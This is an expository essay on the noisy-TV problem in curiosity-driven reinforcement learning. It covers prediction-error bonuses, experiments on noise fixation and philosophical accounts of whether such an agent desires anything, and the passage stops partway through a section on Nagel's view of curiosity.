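# What a curious agent wants when it is captured by a noisy TV

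## How a curiosity bonus works and why random noise captures the agent

The noisy-TV problem is a failure of exploration in artificial agents that learn from reward. Designers give some of these agents extra reward for encountering things they cannot predict, and call this curiosity. It usually works, because unpredictable places tend to be ones the agent has not yet learned about. But static on a television stays unpredictable however long the agent studies it, so the extra reward never runs out, and the agent may stay in front of the set and stop exploring. The term "noisy TV" covers any source of observations that stays unpredictable in this way. In noise fixation, an agent keeps returning to such a source instead of exploring further.

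### Agent, reward and world model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called the reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a video game frame, and takes an action. It then receives a reward and the next observation. The agent's policy is the rule that picks its actions. In most current systems the policy is a neural network that takes in the observation and outputs a probability for each available action. Training adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward become more probable.

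An agent is usually trained to maximize the expected sum of all future rewards, with each reward shrunk by a discount factor for every step of delay. Many agents also learn an estimate of that sum, called a value, for each state or action. An agent can learn to cross an empty corridor because the corridor has a high value, since it gives no reward itself but leads to a room that does. In the same way, a noisy TV can draw an agent from the far end of a building.

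A curious agent also has a world model, which predicts what the agent will observe after an action. Training adjusts the world model to make its predictions more accurate and adjusts the policy to get more reward. It does not push the policy toward accurate predictions unless the designer makes accuracy part of the reward.

### Reward for failed predictions

Curiosity became popular for tasks in which reward is rare. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) used a navigation task built on the video game Doom. The map has nine rooms joined by corridors, and the agent earns 1 for finding a vest and 0 for everything else. From the farthest starting room, the shortest route takes about 350 steps. An agent that begins by moving at random will hardly ever reach the vest, and until it does, it can't learn from the reward because every action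 has earned 0.

A curiosity bonus is a reward that the agent's own program computes from what the agent observes and predicts. It either replaces the task's reward or is added to it. The most common kind is proportional to prediction error, the difference between what the world model predicted and what the agent then observed.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, set out the two standard forms. Write x for the current observation, a for the action and x′ for the next observation. Write φ(x′) for the features of x′, a list of numbers that a neural network extracts from the image. (If φ changes nothing, the features are simply the pixels.) Where the world model puts out a probability for every possible outcome, the bonus is the surprisal:

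bonus = −log p(φ(x′) | x, a)

An outcome to which the model gave probability 1 earns nothing. One at even odds earns 0.69, and one at a thousand to one earns about 6.9. Surprisal measures how improbable the observation was, which is a different thing from information gain, or how far the observation changes the agent's beliefs about how its world works. Where the world model puts out a single best guess, f(x, a), the bonus is a squared distance:

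bonus = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

The two forms are closely related. If we treat the guess as the centre of a bell curve of fixed width, the surprisal of the outcome is the squared distance between the guess and the outcome times a constant, plus another constant. Burda and colleagues used the squared distance for that reason, and other designs use the distance without squaring it.

Either way, the bonus is high where the agent has spent little time and falls as the world model learns, so the agent moves on to somewhere new. In the Doom task, an agent with only the task reward failed once it had to start 270 steps from the vest. With the bonus added, it learned the task quickly, and it reached a perfect score in 66% of runs from the farthest room. Pathak and colleagues also trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with the bonus alone, and it got through more than 30% of the first level. Burda and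 colleagues then trained agents on the bonus alone in 54 environments, most of them Atari video games. With features of the kind Pathak and colleagues had introduced, these agents collected more game points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. These results date from 2017 and 2018, but they explain why researchers would keep a bonus with a known flaw.

### Error that learning can and cannot remove

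Prediction error is a flawed curiosity bonus because it has several causes. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists four: the predictor has seen too few similar examples; the thing it predicts is random; it lacks necessary information or is too limited a model to fit the truth; or training fails to find the best version of the predictor. Prediction error is a good guide to where an agent should explore only when it comes from a shortage of examples.

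Reducible error is the part that more learning can remove, and irreducible error is the part that no learning can. (The technical literature speaks of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.) For squared error the split is exact. Suppose the world model guesses g for a quantity with mean m and variance v. Its expected squared error is

(g − m)² + v

Learning moves the guess g towards m, which shrinks the left-hand term to zero. The variance v remains because it is a property of the quantity, not the guess. A bonus computed from the total doesn't separate the two terms.

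A worked example shows how much this matters. It starts from the noisy screen that Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, built for their experiments. The screen has 200 pixels, and on each visit every pixel comes up black (0) or white (1) by the toss of a fair coin. The best prediction for each pixel is 0.5. A bolder model that committed itself to a definite pattern of black and white would get about half the pixels wrong and do worse, with an error of about 10. The model that says 0.5 everywhere is off by exactly 0.5 on every pixel, whatever the screen shows, so its error is

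√(200 × 0.5²) = √200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07

The bonus is 7.07 on the first visit and is still that large on the millionth, even though the world model has by then learned everything there is to learn about the screen.

A learnable room next to the screen also starts with an error of 7.07, but the error halves at each visit as the world model learns the room's layout. The successive bonuses are 7.07, 3.54, 1.77 and so on, and their sum approaches 14.14 without reaching it.

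| Visit | Room: bonus | Room: total so far | Screen: bonus | Screen: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| 2 | 3.54 | 10.61 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 3 | 1.77 | 12.37 | 7.07 | 21.21 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 14.13 | 7.07 | 70.71 |

Two visits to the screen yield as much as the room can ever yield in total, and three visits yield more. If the errors are squared, the screen yields 50 per visit and the room 66.7 in total, so two visits are enough to exceed the room. The screen also remains better when future rewards are discounted. With unsquared errors and a discount factor of 0.99 per visit, staying at the screen is worth about 707 and staying in the room about 14.

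Adding more rooms does little to keep the agent away from the screen. A hundred such rooms provide a total prediction error of 1,414, which the screen matches in 200 visits. The agent may settle at the screen before it has used up the rooms, because a fresh room offers no more on the first visit than the screen does on every visit, and the agent has to walk to the room. Only a place whose error starts well above 7.07 could draw the agent away, and only until that error fell.

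Bhaskara and Wang ran the experiment on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. In one half, each cell showed its own fixed pattern of 200 pixels. In the other, each pixel was set by a fresh coin toss. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error stopped visiting the learnable half within the first few thousand of 35,000 steps. At the end, its average error on the learnable cells was 7.11. A model that guessed 0.5 for every pixel would have scored 7.07, so the agent had learned nothing useful about the half it could have learned. An agent that moved at random got its error down to 2.35. The set-up was deliberately simple, with no walls to slow a random walker and a starting point on the edge of the noisy half, so the gap between the two agents would differ in other set-ups.

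### From boredom to a television in a maze

The problem is almost as old as the method. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist then in Munich, published the first curiosity bonus based on prediction error in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). The agent earned reward whenever its world model predicted wrongly. Boredom was supposed to follow automatically. As the model learned, its errors would shrink, and so would the reward, until the agent turned to something else.

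In a second paper of the same year, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Schmidhuber pointed out that in a partly random environment, the agent will concentrate on the inherently unpredictable parts and keep collecting reward there, even though there is no reason to expect its world model to improve. He later wrote in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (2005) that the original scheme had "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that the model would improve wherever its error was high. His remedy was to reward learning progress, the improvement in the model's predictions, instead of the error.

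Pathak and colleagues nevertheless went back to prediction error in 2017, partly because they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. They credit Schmidhuber with the example of an agent watching white noise on a television, and they add the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. Modelling the breeze is hard, and predicting the pixel position of every leaf is harder still, so the error stays high and the agent remains permanently curious about the leaves, though their motion makes no difference to anything it does.

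Their solution was to change what the world model has to predict. They divided the sources of change in an agent's view into things the agent controls, things it does not control but that can affect it (such as another driver's car), and things it neither controls nor is affected by (such as the leaves). They argued that good features should represent the first two and leave out the third. To get such features, they trained a network to predict, from two successive observations, which action the agent took between them. Fluttering leaves carry no information about the action, so encoding them does not help the network make this prediction. The world model then predicts only these features, and the bonus is its prediction error.

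This worked for noise that was merely in view. Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of the agent's image in the Doom task with white noise, and the agent with the action-based features still achieved a perfect score. A version that predicted raw pixels struggled, although it had solved the same task without the noise. But the argument has a gap, because the side task favours whatever helps to identify the agent's own action and gives no direct reason to keep the other driver's car. Burda and colleagues also noted that the features may miss important things that the agent cannot immediately affect.

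Burda and colleagues had seen no noise fixation in their game experiments, so they built an environment to produce it. They started with a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent began in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. With that reward alone, it did not find the goal in any trial. With a curiosity bonus added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent one more action, which changed the channel at random.

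The experimenters compared two feature spaces, each with and without the TV. One was the action-based kind from Pathak and colleagues. The other used random features, which come from a randomly initialised neural network that is never trained. The TV drastically slowed learning, but in some runs that were long enough, the agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

Those late recoveries matter because the TV is often described as inescapable. Burda and colleagues do not explain them, but one likely factor is that the agent was also trained on the reward at the goal. Once it had reached the goal by chance a few times, that reward would have competed with the curiosity bonus from the TV. The experiment is also only indirect evidence of fixation, because slow progress in the maze suggests time lost to the TV but does not measure it. It supports the claim that a controllable source of noise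 badly delays a curious agent, but it does not show that the delay is always permanent.

### Why a remote control defeats the filter

Action-based features screened out white noise in Doom, where the agent's actions didn't produce the noise, but failed to protect the agent in the maze, where they did. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent in the maze as holding a remote control.

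When the agent can't control the TV, the static flickers in the same way whether the agent walks, turns or stands still. The static therefore doesn't help a network infer the agent's action from two successive images, so the network's features omit it and the world model never has to predict it.

With a remote control, the agent changes the picture on the screen by pressing a button, so a different channel in the second of two images is strong evidence that the agent pressed it. The network extracts features from each image separately, so it can use this evidence only if those features contain some information about what is on the screen. The channel therefore gets through the filter. The world model must now predict which channel will come up next, which is impossible because the choice is random. The agent can produce this irreducible error whenever it likes by pressing the button again.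 Burda and colleagues concluded more generally that an agent that is itself the source of randomness can reward itself without making any progress.

Later experiments support this. Mavor-Parker and colleagues used a simple grid world in which one otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. An agent with a plain prediction-error bonus explored well without the noise but little with it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) tested both kinds of noise in a three-room maze, using a wall of flickering pixels that was always there and an idle action that replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. The established methods performed worse with both, especially when the agent's own action triggered the noise. In a separate test, an agent with action-based features had to explore the possible positions and speeds of a car in a valley. It covered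 91% of the possibilities in the ordinary version but 13% once it had an action that produced random observations, a relative fall of 85.9%. Part of that fall comes from the test's design, because the noisy action also froze the car. Still, an agent with a bonus for disagreement among an ensemble of world models lost only a third of its coverage in the same test.

Noise can capture a curious agent without an experimenter adding a noisy TV to its environment. Mavor-Parker and colleagues report natural sources of randomness even in Atari games, which researchers had long treated as deterministic.

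### Lawful processes that look like noise

A source can capture an agent without being random. Burda and colleagues observe that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model, or an incomplete view of the environment can cause the same problem. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, gives the example of the digits of π. A very short program can compute all of them, so they are not random, but a simple statistical learner that sees only a limited window of earlier digits will predict the next one no better than chance.

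Suppose the 200-pixel screen shows successive stretches of π in binary, with black for 0 and white for 1. An ordinary world model will settle on 0.5 for every pixel, and its error will stay at 7.07, the same as for coin tosses, so the agent will behave just as it does in front of static. A world model that could discover the program generating the digits would bring the error to zero, and the agent would move on.

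Whether error is irreducible therefore depends on the learner as well as on the source. Bhaskara and Wang make the same point about their own method, which estimates the error that will remain after training. If the model has limited capacity, that error includes errors about things that are learnable in principle but that this model will never learn. A bigger network, or a memory of what happened a minute ago, can let one agent learn to predict something that stays unpredictable to another.

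### The problem today, and the questions it raises

The experiments of 2017 and 2018 used small networks and simple games. Researchers have since proposed many bonuses that resist noise better, including practical measures of learning progress, but Hou and colleagues still described robust exploration near noisy TVs as an open problem in September 2025. *Learning to See through Action* (2026), a robotics paper, still computes curiosity from the errors of the robot's vision and world models.

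The word "curiosity" is also used for agents built on large language models, where it often means something else. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that these agents mostly vary how they sample from a model whose weights stay fixed, rather than acting to improve a model of their surroundings. If they are right, noise fixation in the sense used here requires a world model that learns as the agent acts and a reward tied to that model's failures, not just an agent that tries many different things.

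An agent with a curiosity bonus and a TV that shows random channels can end up pressing the button forever to see which channel comes next. It is natural to say that the agent wants something, which raises two questions. The first is what it wants: knowledge, which it mistakes noise for; surprise for its own sake; the bonus signal; or nothing definite. The second is how to diagnose the fixation. It might be a compulsion. It might be wireheading, in which an agent gets reward by acting on the reward signal or the machinery behind it, instead of on what the reward was meant to track. Or the agent might be rationally pursuing a misspecified desire, a desire for something other than what its designer meant it to want.

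## Whether a reinforcement learner wants anything, and what would fix the object of its want

Whether the agent with the remote control literally wants to see the next channel depends on what a desire is. If the agent does have a desire, something must also determine the desire's content, the state of affairs that would satisfy it.

### Desire as action and desire as reward

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on the most widely held theory of desire, to want something is to be disposed to act to get it. If Nora wants tea, that is because she is disposed to get some, and her pleasant thoughts about it are a side effect. An agent that crosses a building to reach a TV and press its button easily meets this standard.

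The standard may be too easy to meet. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it, so it seems wrong to say he wants the radios on. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, cites the case as a reason to look beyond action.

The philosophers Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly developed the main alternative discussed here, the reward theory of desire. On this theory, to want P for its own sake is "to constitute P as a reward", and a reward is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. In this learning, the brain's reward system uses representations of what is going on to compute how much reward is arriving, then subtracts the amount it had predicted. A positive difference strengthens the behaviour that led to it, and a negative difference weakens that behaviour.

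Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back as his partner approaches. The partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, then the smile, or the approval behind it, is a reward for him, and he wants it. He still wants it when he is asleep, because the desire is a lasting organization of his brain that lets a representation of approval help to produce the signal. Radioman is only disposed to act, so on this theory he doesn't want the radios on.

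The theory covers only things wanted for their own sake. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, gives the example of coffee. Drinking it may be rewarding, while grinding the beans has value only because it leads to the drinking.

The theory requires neither feelings nor a body, so it can apply to machines. In *Can Machines Have Desires?*, Tan (2019) applied it to actor-critic learners, a common design in which one part of the program chooses actions and another estimates their value. Tan concluded that these learners could have desires, provided they can represent the things they are supposed to want. That condition is hard for a curious agent to meet.

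### What takes the place of P

On the reward theory, a curious agent wants P only if it represents P and that representation helps to produce the learning signal. An agent that earns points for finding a vest in a video game may not meet this condition. The game detects that the agent has found the vest and sends it a reward of 1, so the agent need not represent the vest as the source of the reward. A curiosity bonus fits the theory better, because the agent's program computes it from the agent's own representations. As Haas points out, animals are in a similar position because nothing outside them awards them points, so their brains must somehow turn sensations into rewards.

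The representations in question are the world model's prediction and the features of what the agent then observed, which the program compares to get the bonus. The picture on the screen can't be P, because the same picture earns a large bonus when the model failed to predict it and none when the model predicted it exactly. Knowledge is not an obvious candidate either, because no step of the calculation represents the world model as having improved, and the bonus shrinks as the model improves.

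The best candidate for what the agent wants is a mismatch between its prediction and its observation. But in Schroeder's account, a representation of what is wanted causes the reward signal, whereas here one number serves as both the representation and the signal. A critic can say that the number is only a reward signal, with no representation of the mismatch causing it. A defender can reply that the number varies exactly with the mismatch and that the program uses it for that reason, which is all it takes to represent a quantity. Even if the defender is right, the agent registers the mismatch without any idea of what a mismatch is, which is less than people usually mean by wanting to be surprised.

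### Agency and planning

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, asks whether such systems are agents at all. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that behaviour counts as action when learning has tied it to an internal state because that state correlates with some feature of the environment. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets this condition. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a program that sorts images into categories, would meet it too, even though it pursues no goal. AlexNet learns to output the label "panda" because certain internal patterns correlate with pandas.

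Butlin therefore proposes two conditions for agency. An agent must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to its inputs, through a process that includes learning. That process must also be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it uses information about how outputs change later inputs and serves to promote a specific form of feedback over a whole episode. AlexNet does not qualify as an agent because its answers don't affect which image comes next.

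Reinforcement learners pass, and a standard algorithm called Q-learning shows how. Write Q(s, a) for the learned value of action a in state s, R for the reward that follows, γ for the discount factor, and Q(s′, a′) for the value of the best action in the next state. After each step the algorithm adjusts Q(s, a) in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

A step along an empty corridor earns R = 0. If it leads to a place where some action already has a high value, the expression is positive and the value of the step rises. Over many trials, the bonus at the TV raises the value of earlier and earlier steps, back to the far end of the maze. The maze agent counts as an agent because it learns this long walk to the TV. Pressing the button alone might not be enough, because Butlin excludes most programs that only learn which of several levers gives the most reward, when pulling a lever doesn't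 change the environment.

Butlin holds that being an agent is the same as having a goal, and that a reinforcement learner's actions serve the goal of greater reward. But he warns that he is not explaining what it is to have a goal in mind, or what separates goal-directed behaviour from habit. His conditions for agency therefore show that the learner in front of the TV is an agent, but don't settle what it wants.

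Planning brings an agent closer to having a goal in mind. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that agents which use a model to search ahead through possible actions can reasonably be said to act for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) makes agency itself depend on modelling the outcomes of one's possible actions. The curious agents of the 2017 and 2018 experiments are hard to classify on either account because they have a world model, but the policy doesn't use it to choose actions. The model predicts the result of an action the policy has already chosen, and the program uses that prediction only to measure its error.

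In a May 2026 talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin proposed that an experience represents something as good or bad only if it picks out a particular thing, such as an action, a state or a stimulus, and motivates a matching response, such as repeating, pursuing or approaching it. Someone who turns left at a junction purely from past conditioning has not evaluated the turn in this way.

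Butlin then considered a simple network trained without a world model. The reward arrives after the network has processed its input, so it can change the network's weights but can't be part of an evaluation of that input. The learned action values are more like feelings of motivation. The value network in the Go program AlphaGo is a better candidate for evaluation, because it rates possible future positions and its ratings influence the next move. Butlin's subject is conscious feeling, but his point about timing also applies to desire. When the maze agent presses the button, the bonus for the next channel doesn't exist yet, and without planning the agent need not represent it in advance.

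### The bonus formula, the values and the policy

Depending on our theory of desire, we could locate the agent's desire in the formula for its bonus, in its learned values or in its policy. Arpaly and Schroeder locate desire in the reward an agent receives, which would put it in the formula. Pober locates it in the reward an agent expects, which would put it in the learned values. Haas has defended a theory that allows either, partly because it can then cover instrumental desires, such as wanting to grind beans to make coffee. A theorist who equates desire with a disposition to act would locate it in the policy.

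Pober's example is Marge, who has never tasted frog legs and is sure she will hate them. She tries some out of politeness and loves them. If desire lies in received reward, Marge arguably wanted frog legs before she tried them, since her brain was already set to respond to the taste. An agent that hasn't found the TV yet is in her position. The reward formula would give it high reward for watching static, but its values and policy don't yet favour the TV.

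The opposite case is easy to construct. Take the 200-pixel screen again, with a bonus of 7.07 per visit and a value of about 707 for staying there. Suppose the experimenters replace the static with a uniform grey, 0.5 on every pixel. The world model already predicts exactly 0.5, so the bonus drops to zero at once. The value doesn't. If each update moves the value a tenth of the way towards its new estimate, the change on one visit is

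0.1 × (0 + 0.99 × 707 − 707) ≈ −0.7

That is 0.1%, so the value takes about 693 visits to halve. An agent that follows its values will stay in front of a blank screen until the value of staying falls below the value of going elsewhere.

The policy can also persist without the bonus or the values. Butlin discusses a system that learns to copy what a reinforcement learner does from examples of correct outputs. A copy of the maze agent would have no bonus and no values, but it would still walk to the TV and press the button.

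| Situation | Bonus | Value of staying at the screen | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen shows static | 7.07 per visit | About 707 | Go to the screen and stay |
| Screen has just turned grey | 0 | Still about 707 | Go to the screen and stay |
| Copy of the policy alone | None | None | Go to the screen and stay |

The contents also differ. The formula rewards a failed prediction anywhere in the building, whereas the high value is attached to one screen and the policy produces particular movements. When the agent is in front of the grey screen, Arpaly and Schroeder could say that it still wants failed predictions but has gone to the wrong place for them. Pober could say that it wants the screen. On the action theory, even the copy wants to go to the screen, although Butlin would not count the copy as an agent, because its training was insensitive to instrumental value.

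De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues that the reward signal in people is evidence about a further quantity that the mind is trying to estimate, much as a signal from the retina is evidence about how far away an object is. The experience of depth is about the object's distance, not about the retina. In the standard set-up for artificial agents, however, a single number both trains the agent and defines success. The account would apply to a curious agent only if the agent had some further target that the bonus could be evidence of.

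### Flies, pellets and the possibility of error

Wherever the desire is located, a theory of content must explain what the states there are about. The standard test case is a frog that flicks out its tongue at passing flies, and also at small pellets that an experimenter tosses past it. In both cases a small, dark, moving shape triggers a state in the frog's visual system. If the state means "fly", the frog is mistaken about the pellet. If it means "small, dark, moving thing", the frog is right both times, and it is hard to see how it could ever be wrong. A good theory must allow for error and select one content from the many that fit.

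Ruth Millikan and Dretske both hold that a state's content depends on its history. On most versions of Millikan's view, the content comes from the function of the systems that use the state. The frog's digestion needs food, so the state means something like "food", and snapping at the pellet is an error. But flies, food and moving specks occurred together throughout the frog's evolution, and critics doubt that this history can single out one of them.

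Dretske appeals to learning instead. On his view, when learning gives an internal state control of some behaviour because the state indicates something, the state acquires the function of indicating that thing. This theory hardly applies to inborn reflexes, and it also has a problem with learned behaviour, which Buckner (2021) shows in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* using the example of a feeding bird. If indicating a fly requires a perfect correlation with flies during learning, the content is definite, but the bird cannot have made any mistakes while it was learning. If a looser correlation is enough, mistakes are possible, but the same state also indicates houseflies, prey and dark specks, all of which were correlated with the reward.

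We could also ask what would satisfy the desire. Haziza (2022), in *Curious to Know*, argues that only knowledge satisfies curiosity, partly because it sounds incoherent to say "I know who won the game, but I'm curious who won the game." Frogs and maze agents don't say such things, so we would have to look at what makes their behaviour stop, which is a poor guide to what they want. A stomach full of pellets might stop the frog from snapping, and an appetite-suppressing pill stops a person from eating, but it doesn't follow that the frog wanted pellets or that the person wanted the pill.

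On Buckner's own theory, a state is about whatever the agent reliably tends to get better information about as it learns from prediction errors. If an animal spits out the pellet and gradually learns to tell pellets from prey, its state was about prey all along, and the early snap was a mistake by the animal's own standards. Buckner regards frogs as very inflexible learners, so a modest content such as "small, dark, moving thing" looks more promising for them. If that is the content, the frog makes no error when it snaps at the pellet. On this theory, content depends on corrections that an animal may not have made yet, so two animals that behave alike today could have states with different contents.

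A noisy TV raises the same difficulties for a curious agent as the pellet does for the frog. The agent's designers chose a prediction-error bonus because such bonuses usually lead to exploration, so watching the TV is an error by the standard of their choice. But judged by its training, the agent is doing exactly what it learned to do, since training strengthened button-pressing because pressing brought a bonus.

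Looking for signs of satisfaction doesn't settle what an agent wants. An agent leaves a learnable room once it has nothing more to learn there. This could be because its curiosity is satisfied, or because it wants failed predictions and the room no longer produces any.

Buckner's approach suggests that different parts of the agent have different contents. Correcting prediction errors makes the world model represent the rooms more accurately, while correcting errors in the values makes them better estimates of the future bonus. Visiting the TV does not count as a mistake under either kind of correction.

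### The case for a habit and nothing more

These results suggest a deflationary view, on which the agent has a reinforced habit and no definite object of desire. The habit seems to explain all of the agent's behavior, since pressing the button brought a bonus and training therefore made pressing more probable. Adding that the agent presses because it wants surprise or knowledge predicts no further presses. The grey screen supports this view, because the agent may keep returning for hundreds of visits after the bonus has gone. Haas describes a habit-based system as one that chooses actions by the values it learned in the past, while a goal-directed system looks ahead to their outcomes.

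Arpaly and Schroeder can deny that Radioman has a desire because the original case includes no learning signal. Pober mentions a harder version in which turning on radios, and nothing else, produces the right signal in Radioman's reward system. A curious agent in front of a TV is close to this second Radioman, so anyone who still doubts that he wants the radios on should also doubt that the agent wants anything from the TV.

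The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* that a desire to know would have to contain a representation of knowing or learning. Researchers disagree about whether even monkeys can represent their own states of mind as such. Yet young rats explore every corner of a new maze, and monkeys and pigeons will give up some reward to find out early whether a reward is coming, even though they can't change whether it comes. Carruthers concludes that these animals are curious and that curiosity is not a desire to know.

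He compares curiosity with hunger. The function of hunger is to get nutrients into the body, but a hungry animal need not represent nutrients. It may only aim to eat the thing in front of it, or feel an urge to eat it. Likewise, he argues, signals of ignorance set off urges to approach, sniff or look closely. These actions seem attractive to the animal, and the learning that follows is rewarding. The animal doesn't need to ask itself a question such as "what is around here?", and he calls talk of an implicit question "a mere gloss" on the real explanation.

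A deflationist can apply the same standard to the maze agent and conclude that it wants neither to know nor to be surprised, because nothing in it represents knowing or being surprised as such. On Carruthers's account, animals' curiosity does have content, namely the investigative actions they anticipate and the likely consequences of those actions. But an agent that never anticipates the results of its actions lacks even that content.

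### Replies to the deflationary view

Haziza rejects the demand that the agent have a concept. He sees no reason to deny that an agent can have mental states with the content p if it can consistently detect whether p is the case and, when it is not, acts in ways that reliably bring p about. He also notes that we say a cat wants to look out of the window. Looking is a perceptual state, so if everyday descriptions show that animals can be curious, they also show that animals can have desires about their own states.

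This reply gives the maze agent something it might want, though perhaps not knowledge. When nothing in the environment is random, prediction error tracks the agent's ignorance fairly well, and exploring reduces that ignorance. Static breaks both links, as happened in Bhaskara and Wang's grid. A failed prediction fits Haziza's test much better than knowledge does, because the agent's program measures prediction failure and its policy reliably produces it in front of a TV. The philosopher Jennifer Nagel, by contrast, argues that curiosity aims at knowledge.

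A state can be about something even when its object is indefinite. Even if nothing settles whether the frog's state is about flies or food, it is clearly not about herons. Likewise, the maze agent's state may have nothing to do with the vest, even if nothing settles whether it is about failed predictions, a larger bonus or this particular screen.

A habit also explains less once the surroundings change. If the first screen stays grey, a second one shows static, and the agent keeps learning, then with enough exploration it will eventually leave the first screen and settle at the second. Its habits change, but it keeps ending up where its predictions fail. We should expect this if the desire is a lasting organization of the whole learner, as Schroeder holds. The deflationist can answer that training has replaced one habit with another. The disagreement is then about what we are ascribing the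 desire to. A bundle of habits is a good description of a policy that has stopped learning, but not of a learner still being trained on its bonus.

The deflationary view is weakest for agents that plan. Butlin describes an algorithm called R-Max, which keeps one table of where each action leads and another of the reward to expect in each state, and searches several steps ahead before it acts. A curious agent built this way would leave the grey screen as soon as its table showed a bonus of zero there and a better prospect elsewhere. It would choose a room because of the bonus it expected there, which is much closer to having a desire with an object. But that estimate is a single number, and it would be the same whether the agent wanted the failed prediction or the bonus that the failure produces.

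## The view that the agent wants knowledge and mistakes noise for it

Perhaps the agent at the TV wants knowledge, and static triggers the signal it uses to detect knowledge without providing any. Nagel (2023) argues in detail for a view of this kind in *Natural curiosity*. She is writing about animals, and holds that curiosity, in rats and octopuses as much as in people, is a desire for knowledge for its own sake. She uses artificial agents to explain how such a desire could work. Like others in the field, she attributes mental states to these agents, but she adds that a sceptic can treat them as models of minds instead.

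### How surprise could serve a desire for knowledge

Nagel uses "knowledge" to mean a state of mind that an agent can have only towards truths, unlike belief, which can be false. She argues that reinforcement learners can have knowledge in this sense, and gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Late in a game, AlphaZero often correctly ranks one move above the rest. A ranking that had won one game by luck would not have lasted, because slightly different play in later games would have exposed it. Nagel counts the ranking as knowledge because it is stable as a result of being true, and because it guides what the program does.

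Nagel's argument about curiosity starts from how animals learn. Their most basic method is to correct wrong predictions, so they gain knowledge when events violate their expectations. She cites the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, who made the stronger claim in 1972 that "organisms only learn when events violate their expectations." She then proposes that surprise works as a reward. Researchers now think that the bursts of dopamine on which learning depends follow all kinds of surprising experiences, not just surprising rewards. An animal will therefore tend to repeat the kinds of actions that led to surprises. Since surprises usually teach it something, an animal with an appetite for surprise will keep gaining knowledge, and Nagel concludes that this appetite amounts to a desire to gain knowledge.

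The theory explains why a curious animal keeps moving. The animal has an appetite for surprise, and correcting its predictions removes surprise, so it goes looking for more. The theory also lets an animal be curious without any idea of what knowledge is, because it only has to feel surprise. This is meant to answer Carruthers's objection that a desire to know would have to contain a representation of knowing.

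AlphaZero learned chess without any curiosity, so Nagel has to explain what curiosity adds. A chess game produces a result after about 40 moves a side, whereas food and mates turn up rarely and after long delays. An animal's situation is closer to the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player searches 99 rooms and, by one estimate, random play reaches the first reward once in 500,000 attempts. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, also lacked curiosity, and in results from 2020 it had not scored a point after a million rounds of training. An average human scores about 4,700. Animals that find only food and mating rewarding should therefore lose out to animals that also find gaining knowledge rewarding, and natural selection should favour curiosity. On this account, the function of curiosity is to help animals gain knowledge faster.

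### Thirst and its signal

Nagel uses thirst to show that the signal behind a desire need not be what the desire is for. Certain neurons in the forebrain respond to changes in the concentration of ions around them, and this response makes the animal thirsty. But the function of thirst is to keep fluid balance throughout the body within the narrow range in which cells work best, not to maintain a certain concentration around a few neurons. The ion concentration is a proxy for that balance, and some diseases make it an inaccurate one. Similarly, she argues, the brain directly detects surprise, which usually but not always marks a gain in knowledge. An illusion can surprise an animal and leave it with a false belief.

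By this comparison, the maze agent's fixation on noise is a failure of the proxy. If a drink restored the ion concentration around those neurons but did nothing for the rest of the body, an animal might keep drinking it while becoming dehydrated. We would say that the animal was thirsty and the drink had fooled it, not that it desired an ion concentration. Likewise, the agent at the TV would still have the desire that took it through the rest of the maze, not a new desire for randomness, but prediction error would no longer be a good sign of what it wanted.

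But the thirst comparison involves the ion concentration, the water and the fluid balance. It gives us good reason to think the animal doesn't want an ion concentration, though it doesn't show that the animal wants fluid balance. We would ordinarily say that it wants water, or wants to drink. Carruthers makes this point about hunger, and Nagel reports that Carruthers once made it about fear too, arguing that a frightened animal can run without representing safety.

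Nagel also argues that if curiosity aimed only at settling on an answer, a false answer would serve as well as a true one, and curiosity would make animals bolder without making them better informed. This is a good reason to think that curiosity exists because it produces knowledge, but a weaker reason to think that a curious animal wants knowledge, because the animal could want something else that usually leads to knowledge.

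### The static screen and the dark room

Nagel borrows two examples from Schmidhuber, who in 2010 imagined an agent with a camera in two places. In a dark room, the view never changes and the agent can soon predict everything. In front of a screen of white noise, it can never predict what comes next. By the usual measures of information theory, the screen is full of information and surprise, but Schmidhuber rejects those measures. He calls both places boring because neither lets the agent make further progress in compressing what it sees, which means finding a shorter description from which it could recover everything it saw.

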